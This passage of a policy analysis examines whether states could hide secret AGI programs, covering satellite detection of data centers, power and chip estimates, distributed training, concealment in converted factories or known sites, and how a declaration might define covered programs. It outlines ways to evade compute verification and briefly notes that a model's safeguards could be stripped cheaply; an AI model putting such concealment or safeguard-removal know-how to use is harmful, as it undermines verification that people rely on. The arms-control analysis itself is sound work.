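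Sensors can reduce the bias but not remove it. A worldwide monitoring system detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, but North Korea also announced them, so this record is not evidence of how well the system would detect a small test that a state tried to hide. A suspected nuclear explosion in 1979, known as the Vela incident, still has no agreed explanation.

The argument from deterrence is weaker for AGI. A government could use a secret AGI system to break into rivals' computers or speed up weapons research, and both might work better if nobody knew the system existed. But a government that wanted to sell the system's services or impress its voters would have to reveal it. The historical record cannot show which motive would be stronger, so it would be unwise to assume that unknown AGI programs are as rare as unknown nuclear ones seem to be.

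### What carries over to AI

The evidence about insiders probably applies most directly to AI. An AGI program would need researchers who understand how to train frontier models, and most of them work for companies, move between jobs and know people at rival firms. Former colleagues might notice if 30 well-known engineers left for an employer that none of them would name. But AI researchers often leave to start companies that say little about their plans, so a single departure would be almost no evidence of a secret program. The EUV project also recruited recently retired engineers, whose absence from the industry needed no explanation.

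Most of the atomic spies volunteered because of their beliefs, and a researcher who thought a secret AGI program might endanger everyone would have an equally strong motive to leak. Limiting the program to a few hundred researchers at a secure site, as Aschenbrenner envisions, would reduce the number of possible leakers, but the spies at Los Alamos worked under similar conditions.

A hidden nuclear program can leave physical evidence for years after it ends. Inspectors found uranium at Al Kibar after Syria had demolished the reactor and built over the site. Training an AI model leaves no comparable residue, and an operator can delete the records and use the same chips to serve customers the next day. Inspectors might therefore have to detect a secret AI program while it is running or find someone willing to describe it.

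Biopreparat and Tuwaitha are worrying precedents for the covert use of data centers. Both did real civilian work that provided cover for the secret work, and visits by outsiders were not enough to expose it. AI offers better cover than either, since the same data center can do civilian and secret work. The chip purchases would also look ordinary, because cloud companies routinely order tens of thousands of AI chips, though a state could not buy a new EUV machine for China without attracting attention.

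AI may also change how quickly outsiders discover secrets. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a contest between technologies that help states hide nuclear work and technologies that help others detect it. In one scenario the hiding technologies soon stop improving, and in another AI makes them improve almost exponentially while detection advances in steps. These outcomes differ so much that past detection rates are a poor basis for forecasting. A similar contest is likely over AI programs, since a government could use AI to monitor its staff for leaks while its rivals used it to search trade data and satellite images.

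## Whether a frontier-scale AI data center can be hidden

A state would find it very hard to hide a new data center large enough to train a frontier model, because such a site draws as much electricity as a small city and turns nearly all of it into heat. The number of chips inside is easier to hide, and what they are doing is easier still. A government that wanted to break its declaration would therefore do better to use a known data center than to build a secret one.

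Harris and Harris's sources think an AGI project would use too much energy to hide. They are probably right about a huge new campus, but it is less clear that energy use would expose a state that reused an old factory, split the work among smaller sites or quietly took over part of a commercial cloud.

### What satellites can see

A data center that uses 200 megawatts of electricity has to get rid of 200 megawatts of heat. If it did this only by evaporating water, it would need about 7,000 metric tons a day. Most large sites therefore have bulky cooling equipment on the roof or beside the buildings, where satellites can photograph it.

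According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts can tell a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory by looking for three features together: cooling units, backup generators and a substation. The cooling units are usually rectangular boxes with fans on top. The generators, most of them diesel, stand in rows along the building. The substation connects the site to the power grid. American substations are usually open lots full of metal equipment, but Chinese ones often sit inside a plain building, so only the cables show.

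Some data centers lack the most useful of these features. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

Construction is easier to spot than operation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten meters wide, fine enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months to get from concept to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Analysts can use that time to forecast a site's growth. Epoch AI expects a fourth building at one site to open in January 2028, because the owner has cleared enough land for it and the third building took 20 months from foundation to operation.

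Cankaya's *Are you secretly training AI?* argues that a state might be able to mask any one of these signs but would struggle to mask them all at once. This is plausible, but the argument is theoretical, and Cankaya did not test it on real sites.

### Turning fans into megawatts

Epoch AI estimates a site's power mainly from its cooling. It studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to learn how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and the number and width of its fans. The calculation is then:

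*power for computing = heat one unit can remove × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. To get the power of the whole site, Epoch AI usually multiplies the result by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which cool their buildings efficiently, and by 1.4 for others.

For example, a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these, Epoch AI's model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The amount of water the cooling system could handle, as stated in a permit for the building, converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

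The method is less reliable than that example suggests. In principle, a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or double what the model predicts. Where Epoch AI could compare the model with another estimate, the model's figure was between 77 and 118 percent of it, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those cases. Epoch AI thinks that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If it estimated 200 megawatts, the true figure would therefore usually be between about 140 and 280.

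Analysts can make larger mistakes if they misidentify equipment. Epoch AI first calculated that a Microsoft building in Wisconsin used 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for its size. The researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

In the United States, paperwork often helps analysts catch such errors. Data centers normally need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications may list the number of generators, the planned buildings and the owner. Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. A government hiding a data center would not publish permits for it, so foreign analysts would have to rely much more on the fans.

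### Turning megawatts into chips

The next step is to estimate how many chips the power could run. If Epoch AI doesn't know how much power the servers use, it multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server, the network and other computing equipment. A chip rated at 1,000 watts then needs 1,740 watts, so a site with 100 megawatts for computing could run about 57,000 of them.

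Analysts often have to guess which type of chip a data center uses from what its owner has been buying. This works fairly well for Google or Microsoft, but a state could fill a site with smuggled or domestic chips, which differ greatly in efficiency.

The computing performance of a data center depends on its chips as well as its power capacity, as Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that the campus has up to 286 megawatts of power capacity for AI computing, about 30 percent as much as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, but only about 7 percent of its computing performance. These estimates imply that Horinger may use up to 3.7 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent, while Colossus 2 uses about 0.85. An analyst who estimated Horinger's performance from its power capacity, assuming it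 had the latest Nvidia chips, would overestimate it about fourfold.

### Two trials of satellite imagery

The FAS study used satellite images to examine two data centers. The first was a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that construction had begun, and images from the day before the announcement showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork seems to have neared completion only around August. Khazna had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

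Satellite images therefore showed progress more accurately than the company's own announcements did. Governments could be similarly optimistic about their sites in their declarations, and their rivals would be able to check those claims.

The other site was the first Colossus data center in Memphis, which SpaceXAI built when it was called xAI. The local utility had labeled two of the substations on a satellite image, with capacities of 8 and 150 megawatts. A third substation was about the same size as the larger one, so it probably supplied another 150 megawatts. The utility's later figures totaled 300 megawatts, which agrees with this estimate. Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment and other calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, a range that includes the correct figure but is too wide to be very useful.

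In April 2025, photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although the company had permission for only 15. Outsiders caught this violation from the air, but they knew where to look and how many turbines the permit allowed.

The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so these trials are not a fully independent test of its methods. The author also acknowledges that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch and cannot show what the computers inside are doing.

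### How many sites outsiders know about

Epoch AI's coverage of AI data centers has grown quickly. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a starting list of 13 large American sites. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 15 percent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By September 2026 it covered 44 percent across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The latest estimate, as of November 6, is 45 percent, with a wide 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent.

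Some of the other 55 percent is probably in ordinary data centers that Epoch AI has not yet studied, so the figure does not measure how much compute is hidden. Epoch AI is a small organization that started with the United States, gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. A national intelligence agency has better satellites than Epoch AI, and it also has spies and intercepted communications.

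The 45 percent figure could also make secret sites look easier to find than they are. Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from a company announcement, a news report or a database, and then looks for it in satellite images. A secret site would provide none of these leads. In one case, Epoch AI knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. Researchers searched the county for newly cleared land and recognized the buildings by their resemblance to Amazon's site in Indiana. It would be much harder to search all of China for a site with an unfamiliar design.

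Researchers also find sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, Epoch AI came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. A rival government could search more systematically by following high-voltage lines and examining the large new buildings they supply. Software might eventually do this across whole countries, but FAS considers automatic detection mostly an idea for now.

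### How much power a training run needs

The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Suppose a state wants to train a model with five times that much, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in 100 days. An H100 chip might perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 40 percent of its rated peak, because chips spend some time waiting for data and for each other.

In 100 days, one chip would perform about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, so the state would need about 145,000 chips. Each chip, with its share of the server and network, would draw 1.4 kilowatts, for a total of about 200 megawatts. Cooling would raise the total to between 240 and 280 megawatts.

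A run ten times larger would need ten times as many chips and as much power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, frontier runs would become ten times larger in about 17 months.

The table repeats the calculation for chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 and Horinger, assuming that they achieve the same share of their peak performance as the H100s do.

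| Training run over 100 days | Chips | Power for computing | Total with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145,000 H100s | 200 MW | 240–280 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Equivalent, at Colossus 2's efficiency | 125 MW | 150–170 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Equivalent, at Horinger's efficiency | Up to 530 MW | Up to 740 MW |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.45 million H100s | 2,000 MW | 2,400–2,800 MW |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | Equivalent, at Colossus 2's efficiency | 1,230 MW | 1,500–1,700 MW |
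| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | Equivalent, at Horinger's efficiency | Up to 5,300 MW | Up to 7,400 MW |

An aluminum smelter is a useful comparison because few other ordinary factories use this much electricity. Smelting a metric ton of aluminum takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours, so a plant that produces 250,000 tons a year draws about 400 megawatts, twice what the smaller run on H100s would need for computing. A smelter that produces a million tons a year draws about 1,600 megawatts, enough for the larger run on recent Nvidia chips but not on H100s.

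Colossus 2 could finish the smaller run in about 13 days and the larger one in about 130.

A new campus in Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia, shows how large a 200-megawatt data center can be. Lebanon 24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* describes satellite images that Al Jazeera's open-source investigators examined. In July 2025 the site was farmland and a small village. About 15 months later its developer, the Chinese company Envision, had delivered a first phase of nearly 200 megawatts to customers. That phase occupies 45 hectares, the area of 63 soccer fields, and its main computing building covers 120,000 square meters. A state that built a site like this in open country could not expect a rival with satellites to miss it.

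China could probably have obtained enough smuggled chips for the smaller run. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into the country through 2025.

These calculations cover one successful training run. A real program would also need chips for experiments, failed runs and for using the finished model, so it could use much more power in total.

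### Old factories

The chip analyst Dylan Patel has pointed out that a state could put a data center inside an existing steelworks or similar factory. The site would already have a large grid connection, security and a reason to use hundreds of megawatts, so analysts following the power lines would find a plant they already knew about.

Such a conversion would still leave clues. The plant would produce less metal and need less ore or scrap, which its customers and suppliers would notice. It would probably also need new cooling equipment, though steelworks often already have cooling towers. A state that owned the plant and its main customers could hide the lost production more easily than a private company.

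Heat-sensing satellites might help detect a data center hidden in a factory. FAS mentions HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that takes thermal images at a resolution of 3.5 meters. These images might show which halls in the factory are hot and whether they stay hot at night. But a working steelworks is hot too, so heat would be better evidence at a plant that had supposedly closed.

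Patel's idea is probably the best way to hide a large site, and it means a rival cannot rely on new construction as its only warning. It would work much better for big industrial countries than for small ones, which have few factories of this size and would find it harder to explain why one had stopped producing.

### Training across several sites

A state could also divide the training among several sites. In ordinary training, thousands of chips process different parts of the data and constantly combine their results. This requires very fast connections, so engineers prefer to put the chips close together. In newer methods of distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before exchanging a much smaller update with the others. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes work by the AI company DeepMind that made this sort of training about 100 times more efficient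 in its use of network capacity. He notes that much AI policy assumes governments can control AI development by watching large data centers, and that distributed training breaks this assumption.

Ten sites of 20 megawatts each could together power the smaller run. They would be hard to detect with either of the main satellite methods. Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites under 100 megawatts, and FAS notes that smaller data centers can fit inside existing commercial buildings without the usual visible signs.

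Ten secret sites need more guards, technicians, network connections and cover stories than one, and an informer at any of them could expose the rest. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers the extreme case, secret training across a very large number of tiny sites, and concludes that discovery would be very likely under a strict international agreement. A few medium-sized sites in a country that had signed only a declaration would be much harder to find.

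### Patience and better methods

The worked example assumes the state is in a hurry. If it allowed a year for the smaller run, it would need about 40,000 H100s and 55 megawatts, or about 34 megawatts with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2. That would fit in a fairly ordinary data center. But public projects would keep advancing, and at fivefold annual growth the leading runs would be five times larger by the time the secret one finished.

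Better training methods have a similar effect. If researchers found a way to get the same result with a tenth of the compute, the run would need only 20 megawatts of H100s for 100 days. Open projects could use the same discovery to train better models, so a hidden project might still be behind. But a government that wants AGI needs only enough compute to reach it, which may be less than the world's largest training run uses. Nobody knows how much compute that is or how quickly the amount is falling.

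As the frontier grows, a competitive program could become harder to hide, while a dangerous one could become easier to hide. A declaration that defined secret programs only by their electricity use would therefore become less useful over time.

### An estimate of what a state could hide

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed forecasts about AI, describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China track nearly all AI chips and inspect each other's data centers. In a passage that a reader quotes below *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates that a competent Chinese effort started a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is equivalent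 to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that someone later discovers the project.

On the assumptions above, 1.5 million H100 equivalents could complete the larger training run in just under 100 days. At Colossus 2's efficiency, they would need nearly 1.3 gigawatts for computing. The estimate therefore does not rule out a very large hidden project, but the project would presumably have to spread across several sites, use industrial sites or wait for more efficient chips.

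Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* is more reassuring about the consequences. Its author, who helped with some of the writing, reports the group's view that investigators could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This depends on the known projects keeping most of the world's chips and on the agreement restricting research that would help a small project catch up.

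A country that only issued a declaration would face no such tracking or restrictions, so it might hide a larger share of its chips and make faster progress with them. The AI Futures Project also says that its uncertainty is substantial and that its team had differing intuitions about covert projects. The estimate is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for its percentages.

### Beijing Military City

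Some people have suggested that a military command center China is building about 20 miles southwest of Beijing is a secret AGI site. Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center* puts it at 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon, and reports that military experts expect it to replace an older command center in the hills nearby.

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggests that the complex might also contain an enormous underground data center. He notes that a command center would explain the guards and the digging. A nearby lake could provide cooling water for the data center and partly mask its heat. Webster also argues that training works better at one huge site than at several distant ones, although newer distributed methods weaken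 this point.

Webster says he found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there in a preliminary, non-specialist look at possible signs of data centers. He adds that a government with a covert program would try to conceal the evidence. That is true, but it applies equally to any large guarded site.

The features he lists don't help much to tell the two possibilities apart, because a command center built to survive a war would also be large, guarded and partly underground. A grid connection of several hundred megawatts, or equipment for removing that much heat, would be better evidence of a data center, since a command center should need far less power. Even these could be hard to see from above if the substation were indoors and the cooling water flowed through buried pipes. Studying the same photographs more closely is therefore unlikely to settle the question. That would probably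 take power records, chip shipments or someone who had worked there.

The most reasonable view for now is that Beijing Military City is a command center, as reported. The speculation still matters to anyone drafting a declaration, because a rival can have similar suspicions about almost any large military site.

### Covert use of known sites

Secret work inside a known data center is the largest gap in what outsiders can see. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much each customer uses, because companies often keep these arrangements secret.

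The smaller training run in the worked example would need only about 13 percent of Colossus 2's computing power for 100 days. The state would not have to build anything, and the site's fans, substations and parking lots would look the same as before. Measuring the site's electricity use might not reveal the run either. Epoch AI says data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, so a site's power use could rise noticeably and still look normal.

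A state could hide a frontier-scale AI data center in many places. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers that China had built or announced by mid-2024. Strider sells intelligence about foreign risks and so has a commercial interest in the subject, and many of the sites may be small or never open, but a state would need only a few. As companies build more large sites, each one attracts less attention. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, and a 200-megawatt building, which would once have been remarkable, is now fairly common among the sites Epoch covers.

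A company could also do the secret work itself. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers whether AI companies might use AI to automate their research and hide the results. If a few months of such research were enough to produce extremely powerful systems, a company might build them in its ordinary data centers before outsiders noticed. With government backing, the company's work could become a secret AGI program without a new site or any unusual purchases.

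The same essay gives several reasons why this might fail. Companies might need to release their latest models to customers in order to improve them, foreign spies might discover the work, and employees might leak it. The first reason seems the weakest, because a company could keep serving an older model while it trained a secret one. The other two are more convincing, and the history of secret projects supports them, but they depend on someone inside the project revealing it, which outsiders can't count on.

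### Site, scale and use

How easily a data center can be hidden depends mostly on its size and whether it is newly built. A major power would probably notice a rival's new 200-megawatt campus before it opened, even if analysts disagreed about its purpose. It could easily miss a 30-megawatt data center in an existing office park, and might miss a much larger one in an old steelworks.

Even when a site's power consumption is known, its computing capacity can remain very uncertain. Suppose analysts estimate that a site uses 200 megawatts for computing but do not know which chips it has. Allowing for an error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the site could hold the equivalent of about 39,000 H100s if its chips were like Horinger's, or about 330,000 if they were like Colossus 2's. Only the upper end of that range could complete the smaller training run in 100 days. A declaration that gave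 an honest range for the number and type of chips would therefore give rivals information they could not get from satellite images.

Satellites can show at most that a data center is running, not what it is used for, so a state could hide an AGI program in one it had declared or rented from a company.

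## Deciding which programs the declaration covers

A declaration has to define the program it forbids in a way that covers a secret AGI effort but not the ordinary classified work that every major power does. If the definition is too broad, the state will break its promise as soon as it signs, while an overly narrow one could let an intelligence agency build AGI without breaking the promise.

A drafter could define which programs the declaration covers by who pays for them, who directs them, how much compute they use or what their systems are for. A promise to keep frontier AI civilian might not be simpler, because soldiers and businesses in both the United States and China now use the same models.

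### Why "civilian" is hard to define

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported the awards at the time, but many of the terms became public only after The Intercept sued the government. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from combat to logistics, and these became the basis of AI tools that now run on the Pentagon's classified networks.

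In May 2026 the Pentagon announced further agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* reports that the Pentagon later added Oracle and that the networks involved handle some of its most sensitive information. Google's deal reportedly allows use for "any lawful government purpose", according to Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks*. Several of the companies have said the military will not use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

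Anthropic was not part of these agreements. It had objected to the use of its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, and the Pentagon responded by labeling it a supply-chain risk and barring contractors from using its tools. Yet according to TechSpot, the military had already used Anthropic's Claude models in the conflict with Iran and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Claude is an ordinary commercial product. A promise by the United States that its armed forces would not use frontier AI would be false as soon as it was made.

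The boundary is at least as unclear in China, where a policy called military-civil fusion encourages the armed forces and civilian industry to share technology. In a letter to the Pentagon, the House Select Committee on China (2025) named Chinese firms that it called "military-civil fusion contributors". It also welcomed reports that a senior Pentagon official wanted to add Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to the US list of companies that aid the Chinese military. BYD is best known for electric cars, so a definition of "military" based on that list would cover much of Chinese industry.

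The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has also sought advanced American chips. According to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), the 2026 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that the PLA wants them for AI-enabled weapons. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) describes an analysis of six years of procurement records that supports this finding. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had said that China's military does not rely on the company's chips. Nvidia also maintains that export controls have effectively shut it out of the Chinese market for AI data centers, although a Reuters review found more than $3 billion in Chinese computing projects that used its restricted chips. Even if the commission is right, an army can want fast chips for targeting or logistics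 without having any interest in AGI.

The most specific recent claims concern Zhipu, a leading AI developer in Beijing. They appear in an annex to the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) by the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee. The report is mainly about American companies' use of Chinese models. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the committees found that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

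Zhipu had rejected an earlier American accusation, saying that the US Commerce Department's move to restrict its access to American technology lacked a factual basis, as Cash reports in *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*. Digital Watch's *Chinese tech company Zhipu questions US trade ban* adds that Zhipu claims to operate lawfully and transparently. Those statements predate the committees' findings and do not address them.

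The committees also examined Chinese military purchasing notices. In October 2024 the PLA sought Zhipu's models for an office network, where it could adapt them. In May 2026 it wanted four families of Chinese models to run on an internal network and help write software, and in July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range. Much of what the PLA wanted to buy resembles what the Pentagon has bought from American companies. A fair definition would have to treat both countries' purchases the same way.

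### Who pays

A funding test would cover any AI work that a state pays for. Payments leave records that a legislature or auditor can check, even when the budget is classified. But governments fund a lot of AI work unrelated to AGI, including research supported by Genesis Mission grants. In China the test might cover most of the leading developers. The foreword to the joint report, as published by the House Homeland Security Committee, claims that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing help these developers bear heavy losses.

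The same test would miss a company that paid for a secret program itself because officials had promised it something in return, such as fast permits or a large contract once the model was finished.

Exempting small payments would not solve the problem, because nobody can tell from a contract's price whether it pays for prototype tools or a large training run. If a chip like the H100 rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $200 million would buy 100 million chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. At its maximum value, any one of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts could have paid for one of the largest training runs of that year. The released documents describe prototype tools instead.

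### Who directs

A direction test would cover work in which officials set the goals or decide who may use the finished model. This test comes closest to what worries a rival, because a government that can reserve a model for itself can use it against other states.

Read literally, though, the test would cover useful supervision. Tucker (2026) reported in August that the administration was working with AI companies on secret safety measures (*As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). An official who tells a laboratory how to contain a dangerous model is directing part of its work, and a declaration should not discourage such guidance. The test would also cover a small translation model that an army trained for its own interpreters.

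It could miss informal influence. The visits to Zhipu might have involved instructions, a sale or a request for advice, and only instructions would amount to direction. A company that depends on the state for money and licenses may also do what officials want without being told to. The Anthropic dispute shows that an American company can refuse the government's terms, but also that refusing can hurt the company. Another company might give in to such pressure, and its contract would not record the reason it agreed.

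A drafter can make it easier to judge whether a state directs a program by listing the powers that count as direction. These could include the right to choose what the model learns to do, to delay or forbid its release, or to have it before anyone else. The list should also cover unwritten arrangements, though these would be much harder to prove.

### How much compute

A compute test would cover any AI training above a stated number of operations. It is the most precise of the tests, but it would cover every frontier model that companies train for their customers. Unless the declaration counts only AI training, the test could also cover machines that never train a model.

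The test would miss work that starts from an existing model. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged Zhipu's newest open-weight model to be the most capable yet released at cyber operations. The committee also claims that a user could remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. At $2 per chip-hour, $5,000 would buy about 3.6 × 10^21 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of a run of 5 × 10^26. A state could also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. Chinese entities are becoming more sophisticated at distilling American models, according to Reuters reporting cited by AsiaOne.

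A declaration that counted only chips on the state's own territory would also leave out chips rented abroad. Chinese companies have used Nvidia chips remotely through data centers in countries such as Malaysia, according to UA.News' *US Commission* (2026), and in November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. Counting each training run separately would make the declaration easy to evade, because an agency could split one project into several smaller runs.

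### What the system is for

A purpose test would cover work intended to produce AGI. Several companies openly pursue AGI, so an ordinary government contract with one of them could look like support for a forbidden program. But an intelligence agency could avoid the test by describing its model as a tool for assisting analysts.

A government might also get close to AGI without making it a goal. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* that Chinese policymakers want to use AI and are not trying to reach AGI. If Chan is right, Beijing could truthfully say it had no AGI program while state-backed laboratories trained models as capable as the best American ones.

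It would be better for a declaration to define the programs it covers by the system being built than by the intention behind it. It could cover general-purpose models, meaning those trained to do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including writing software and doing research. It would then leave out a model that only finds submarines in sonar recordings, whatever a navy planned to do with it.

### Four examples

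The first example is a classified fine-tune, in which a military trains a commercial model further for its own use. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", which a developer might produce by fine-tuning. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the PLA and China's defense industry were likely prioritizing models fine-tuned for intelligence work. The state funds and directs this work, but fine-tuning usually needs little compute. A declaration should not normally cover it, because forbidding it would require both militaries to stop work they already do.

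A nuclear-weapons supercomputer is a harder case. El Capitan, which the United States uses to simulate its weapons, has performed about 1.8 × 10^18 operations a second on a standard benchmark. At that speed it would perform 10^26 operations in about 21 months, so a badly worded compute test could cover it even if it never trained an AI model. But El Capitan could also be used for a large training run. Each of its roughly 44,500 chips is about as fast as an H100 at AI training, and if they ran as efficiently as H100s, they could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 operations in about 11 months. The declaration should therefore exempt the weapons simulations but still apply to other uses of the machine.

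Suppose a company secretly agrees to train a frontier model and give it only to the defense ministry. The company uses its own data center and receives no money until it delivers the model. This is effectively a secret state AGI program, even though the company owns it. A funding test might not cover the arrangement for a year or more, but a direction test would cover it immediately because the ministry already decides who will have the model.

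The last example is an intelligence agency that secretly trains a general-purpose model on its own chips. The agency pays for the work and directs it, so the funding and direction tests would both cover the program, although outsiders might never see the evidence. The agency could evade a purpose test by describing the program's purpose as something harmless. It could also stay below a compute threshold if its training methods were better than the drafters expected.

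In the table, "yes" means that the test would cover the program.

| Example | Who pays | Who directs | Compute | Purpose | Should the declaration cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified fine-tune | Yes | Yes | Usually no | Usually no | Usually no |
| Nuclear-weapons supercomputer | Yes | Yes | No, if only AI training counts | No | Only if it trains a large general-purpose model |
| Company under secret state contract | Perhaps not at first | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the contract is honest | Yes |
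| Intelligence agency's secret run | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the run is large | Not if the agency disguises it | Yes |

Direction and compute work best together. Direction alone would cover the fine-tune and the simulations, and compute alone would cover companies' commercial models. A declaration could define a covered program in words like these:

> This declaration covers any effort to develop a general-purpose AI model in which a state body sets the goals or controls who may use the result, and which uses more than the stated amount of compute in any twelve months. The amount is the total across all sites and contractors, at home and abroad.

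Funding is not part of this definition, but a large classified payment to an AI company would be a good reason to check whether it applied. A company that secretly built AGI on its own would fall outside the definition until officials began to direct the work.

### What to exempt

Under that definition, a state could still run finished models on classified networks, build narrow military systems, and help companies with security and safety testing. The declaration should list these activities as permitted, so that officials don't have to guess whether they are. It should not exempt work merely because it is classified or serves "national security", since that would exempt every secret AGI program.

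Fine-tuning needs the most careful exemption. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^26 operations to train a model that it sells to the public, and an agency uses another 5 × 10^24 to fine-tune it. If the declaration counts the original training, it would cover nearly every fine-tuned frontier model on a classified network. If it counts only the fine-tuning, a company could train a much better model for the agency alone, and the project would be exempt because the agency did so little of the training itself.

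The drafter could count only the added compute when the original model is available to the public, and the original model's compute as well when officials have asked the company to withhold it. The rule should depend on who decided to withhold the model. In 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber capabilities, from general release because it considered the model too dangerous. It would be wrong to treat a company's safety decision like this as proof of a state program.

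### Why a compute threshold ages

A fixed threshold becomes outdated as the largest training runs grow and as better methods let developers do more with the same compute. The table starts with a threshold of 5 × 10^26 operations and is based on the assumption that the largest run is exactly that size when the state signs. It uses Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows fivefold each year, along with an assumption that methods become three times more efficient each year.

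| Years after signing | Largest training run | Threshold as a share of that run | Compute needed to match the best model at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 100% | 5 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 20% | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 4% | 5.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 6.25 × 10^28 | 0.8% | 1.9 × 10^25 |

Three years after signing, the threshold would be less than one percent of the compute used in the largest training run. That would be too low to single out frontier models, and the declaration might cover a routine model that an army had trained to handle its paperwork. The threshold would also be too high to cover every dangerous model, because an agency could by then match the best model from the year of signing with one twenty-seventh of the threshold amount.

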